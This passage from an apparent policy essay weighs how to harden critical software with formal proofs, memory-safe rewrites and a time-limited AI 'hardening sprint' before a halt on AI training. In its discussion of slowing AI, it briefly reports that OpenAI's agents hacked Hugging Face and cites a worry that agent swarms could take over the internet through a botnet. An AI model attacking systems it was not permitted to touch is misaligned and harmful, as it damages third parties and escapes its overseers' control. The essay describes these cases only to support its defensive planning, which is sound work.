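Anthropic and Google DeepMind avoided much of this problem by working directly on compiled programs. People also guided the specifications for Signal, which rest on about 26,000 lines that readers have to trust, including a description of how the processor works. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that seL4 and CompCert, a verified compiler, still had bugs after extensive expert review. Keles would rather name the proved properties than call software "formally verified".

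### How much bug hunting this could replace

*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by Galois, another verification company, raises the hope that security "may no longer depend on racing to patch the next vulnerability". Memory-safe languages alone would fall well short of that. Estimates put memory errors at around 70 percent of flaws in C and C++ code, but more than 80 percent of Android's flaws in 2025 were of other kinds. The Log4j flaw of 2021, which attackers used against government networks, was in software written in Java, which already prevents most memory errors.

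By a rough calculation, a complete conversion to Rust would probably stop no more than about 22 percent of intrusions. Mandiant traced 32 percent of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 to exploits, and the calculation assumes that 70 percent of those exploits used memory errors, which is probably too high. Attackers would also switch to other methods, as IFP expects.

Many of the remaining flaws are logic bugs, such as the forged-certificate flaw in wolfSSL. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. Proof can rule out a logic bug only if somebody has written down the rule it breaks, so defenders will still have to search for these bugs.

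Old equipment is another large gap. Arvinte and Cornelius list low-level firmware, the software built into devices, as an unsolved problem for their tool. Even a successful conversion would not help devices that cannot take updates.

### Whether existing models are good enough

Defenders could continue much of this work during a halt. The Intel translation used Opus 4.6, which is weaker than Mythos, and the proofs for Signal and the 123 libraries also came from existing systems. Many libraries need the same kind of work, so defenders could spend years applying these methods before they ran out of suitable code.

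Defenders would have to adjust some plans in a halt. IFP's proposal relies on models getting better at programming, and IFP advises against spending heavily on specialised translation tools because it expects later models to make them unnecessary. If training were halted, such tools would be a much better investment. In Intel's tool, conventional software keeps the model's task small and rejects bad results.

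A halt would probably set back the harder jobs more. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor treats widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk candidates for proof, and an operating system or browser has many times that number of lines. Later models might prove properties of larger, multithreaded programs or write specifications that match people's intentions more reliably. A proof checker rejects an existing model's bad proofs, but it cannot help the model find a good one.

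Proof would be most valuable if a trailing developer kept training during the halt. If a proof correctly rules out a class of flaw in a program, even that developer's better model cannot find one there. The protection would also last after the halt, when attackers might suddenly get much stronger models.

This makes proof-writing a good candidate for an exemption from the halt. Montenegro thinks defence lacks a test that is easy to run. A proof checker is such a test, at least for properties that somebody can specify, so a developer could reward a model for valid proofs without rewarding it for attacks. But a model that fails to prove a program safe may find a bug that makes it unsafe, and Claude found hundreds of bugs while working on the 123 libraries, according to OpenNET. So a regulator would still have to test whether training a model to write proofs had also made it better at hacking.

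## Hardening critical software before a halt begins

Converting old code and proving it correct would take years, but defenders could do a lot of ordinary repair work before a halt started. In a hardening sprint, AI companies would let defenders use the most capable models for a fixed period to find and fix flaws in critical software, and the halt would begin when that period ended. The software would then have fewer unpatched flaws, so the lack of a better model would hurt defenders less.

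### What a sprint would involve

The organisers would probably start with programs that many other systems depend on and that outsiders can reach over a network. These include operating systems, browsers, cryptography libraries, web software such as PHP, and remote-access products. Publishing the list would reveal little, because attackers could guess most of it, but announcing that a fix was coming could help them find the flaw. In a post quoted in *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dan Lorenc of Chainguard recalls hearing from one of the original researchers that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard independently found the flaw that night.

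Makers of closed-source software could search their own code, but open-source projects would need money for engineers as well as access to models. Maintainers have patched about 90 flaws a month from Anthropic's reports. At that rate, the 680 projects involved would fix only about 540 flaws in a six-month sprint, or fewer than one each. CSIS wants a coalition of companies to give money and technical help to open-source projects, small businesses and utilities, and wants Congress to contribute.

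The organisers could not require that a program have no flaws left, because nobody can count flaws that nobody has found. They could estimate the number by having two teams search separately:

estimated total = (flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B) ÷ flaws found by both

If one team finds 80 flaws, the other finds 60, and 48 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100. The teams have found 92 different flaws between them, so about eight remain. The method assumes the teams' searches are independent, but two teams using the same model would tend to find and miss the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low. The teams should therefore use models from different companies. Even then, the estimate would largely leave out flaws that no existing model can find.

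A program might count as finished when the estimated number of undiscovered flaws was small, its makers had fixed every confirmed serious flaw, and 95 percent of systems running it had installed the fixes. That judgment would apply only to the version checked. CSIS cites a warning that AI introduces new flaws in over 10 percent of its coding work, so the makers would have to check later changes too.

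AI companies should not certify that the hardening is finished, especially if the halt could not begin until they did, because delaying certification would let them keep training. Software makers might be tempted to declare it finished too early. CSIS proposes a new federally funded research centre to collect data on breaches and help coordinate patches. Such a centre could also certify the results of a hardening sprint, though other governments would probably want their own inspectors.

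Some flaws would still be unfixed at the deadline. The certifying body could extend the embargo on them, privately advise operators to shield or disconnect the affected systems, and let repairs continue during the halt. Its list of unfixed flaws would be very valuable to an intelligence agency. CSIS recommends that the US government not reserve for intelligence use any flaw it discovers while reviewing new models, because Chinese models could soon find the same flaw. That reason would be weaker if a halt also stopped Chinese developers, so the agreement would need to explicitly ban using the listed flaws for intelligence.

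### How long it would take

The search itself can be very fast. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) describes a six-hour run in which Chainguard's tool Athena, using Mythos, validated more than a dozen flaws in one open-source project. Most let an attacker run code without logging in. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but even if a thorough search took a hundred times as long, it would finish in less than a month.

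The later steps take longer. The table counts repair and disclosure as one step because the maker writes the patch during the usual 90-day disclosure period. The figures are rough assumptions, in days, for a flaw that does not wait in a queue. The last column gives the latest day of a 180-day sprint on which defenders could find a flaw and still finish dealing with it before the sprint ends.

| Software | Search | Checking | Repair and disclosure | Installation | Total | Latest day to find a flaw |
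|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | 21 | 14 | 14 | 1 | 50 | 151 |
| Browser | 21 | 14 | 42 | 14 | 91 | 110 |
| Open-source library | 21 | 30 | 90 | 43 | 184 | 17 |
| Industrial controller | 60 | 60 | 90 | 365 | 575 | None |

Fixes for cloud services and browsers reach users quickly, so six months could be enough to harden either if the maker has enough engineers. The 43-day figure for a library is Verizon's median time to patch a flaw that attackers are already using, so many organisations would take longer.

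On these assumptions, defenders would have to stop searching libraries after 17 days to finish within the six-month sprint. They would spend most of the sprint on flaws they already knew about.

Industrial equipment does not fit this schedule. The maker may have to test a patch on several generations of hardware, and a plant may stop its machines only once a year. Under the usual disclosure deadline, details of the vulnerability could become public months before the plant could install the fix. A more realistic goal would be to take the equipment off the internet and limit who can connect to it, which many operators could do in six months without a patch.

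### Proposals to harden software and slow AI

CSIS's plan comes closest to a sprint, urging every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences "ideally in the next few months". The deadline is short because CSIS expects China to have models comparable to the best American ones in slightly less than a year, if it does not have them already. CSIS wants the United States to use any lead of several months to fix flaws. But it would limit the government's review of a new model to 30 days and set a high bar for longer delays, so defenders would be preparing for rivals to catch up rather than for a halt.

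In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower gains in AI capability, partly because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei would use "an extra year or two" mainly for alignment, which means making models reliably do what people intend. Better alignment could stop a company's own agents from attacking others, but it would not stop criminals who run open-weight models. Hardening software would help against both, because a botnet grows largely by breaking into poorly protected machines.

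Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and in November still opposed a pause, but also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The November essay proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Defenders could still use the new model, so the wait could serve as a short sprint to harden software. On the assumptions in the table, that would be enough time to harden a cloud service and almost enough to harden a browser.

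Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights and improve alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. The company had also paused the general release of new models until it improved the filters that catch misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a release delay, but Lotz makes clear that it applies to pretraining. The difference matters to defenders because a pause in releases immediately keeps a finished model from most of them, while a delay in pretraining takes nothing from them at first.

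Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's research would continue. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both could be right, because a delay can use up much of one company's lead and still give everyone else very little time. Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period, which Lifland expects to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company keeps it up.

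Congress is considering stronger measures. On 19 November, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would create emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft that followed would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). That is almost as long as the table allows for an industrial controller, so operators could use the interval to prepare, though attackers' models could also improve during that time.

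### What critics of a slowdown say

White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that major developers backed Amodei's September call, but politicians were much less receptive. President Trump refused to slow down because China might catch up. According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium, and former White House adviser David Sacks told Anthropic to go ahead without waiting for permission.

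China's foreign ministry called the appeals "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt efforts to govern AI globally. The complaint has some merit, because Amodei had described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world and wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips while seeking its cooperation. A government has little reason to join a slowdown if it thinks the purpose is to keep it behind.

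A sprint could make this distrust worse. If only the United States and its allies used the best models, Chinese software would enter the halt with more unrepaired flaws, and an American body might hold a list of some of them. China would benefit from fixes to shared software such as Linux, but it would be reluctant to send its government's code to an American company. Each country could instead search its own software and share only the fixes for programs that both use.

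Other critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Lifland believes that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. These critics are mainly worried about losing control of AI, so a successful sprint would not satisfy them.

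### Deadlines, dangerous models and a surge of patches

A sprint's deadline would be easy to extend. Defenders will always know of more flaws to fix, and AI companies would profit from every extra month of training. The agreement could prevent this by starting the halt on a fixed date, whether or not the repairs were finished. Defenders could then finish them with existing models.

A harder problem is that defenders would need the same models whose hacking ability had triggered the halt. CSIS mentions a report that Mythos could breach the US government's most sensitive classified systems within hours. An official could treat that as a reason to switch the model off or to use it immediately to find the weaknesses. A training halt would allow the second option, although wider use raises the risk of a leak.

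The government could reduce that risk by approving users gradually. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that it asked OpenAI in June 2026 to release GPT-5.6 customer by customer. A rule could also start the sprint at one level of hacking ability and the halt at a higher one. Defenders would then begin with somewhat less dangerous models, although an unexpectedly strong model could pass both levels at once.

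Patches could also arrive faster than organisations could install them. If a sprint produced 200 patches and attackers could turn four in ten into exploits, as Mythos did in Anthropic's test, they would gain about 80 exploits to use against organisations that were slow to install the patches. Software makers could release patches in monthly batches, so that an operator had to test and restart its systems six times in six months instead of 200. But a finished patch might then wait almost a month for release, and somebody else could find the flaw in that time.

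Releasing patches in batches would not protect a factory controller that contains the same open-source code as a web server. Once the server's patch is public, attackers can use it to find the same flaw in the controller. The organisers would need to warn equipment makers before releasing such a patch and give operators time to isolate their machines. If a flaw is dangerous only in industrial systems, it may sometimes be better to delay the patch until the operators are ready.

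### Halting first, or only slowing down

Since existing models would keep running, defenders could do most of this work after a halt began. The main technical reason to sprint first is that they could use models that developers finish during the sprint. But a model finished in the fifth month would come too late to help with a browser, and attackers could still steal or copy it during the halt.

The table compares the options if every developer complies. It shows how much the length of tasks that leading models can complete would grow from the start, using METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. The slowdown halves that pace. Task length is only a rough guide to hacking ability. The industrial controller would need about 19 months.

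| Policy | After 6 months | After 19 months |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 3.2 times | 39 times |
| Slowdown to half speed | 1.8 times | 6.2 times |
| Six-month sprint, then a halt | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Halt first, then hardening with existing models | No change | No change |

Halting first seems better for most open-source projects and industrial operators, which already have more to repair than they can manage in six months. A sprint makes more sense if developers are about to finish a model that is much better at writing patches, or if governments need six months to negotiate a halt anyway. A sprint would also be valuable if a trailing developer were likely to keep training, because that developer's models would eventually find flaws that today's models miss.

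During a slowdown, defenders would keep getting better models, which would suit a well-staffed project like Firefox. But so would attackers, and the extra time might be short. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, which is less time than the earlier table allows for a browser.

Lifland would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. Defenders could not know how long such a pause would last, so they would do best to start with flaws they could patch within weeks, including the time users need to install the patches.
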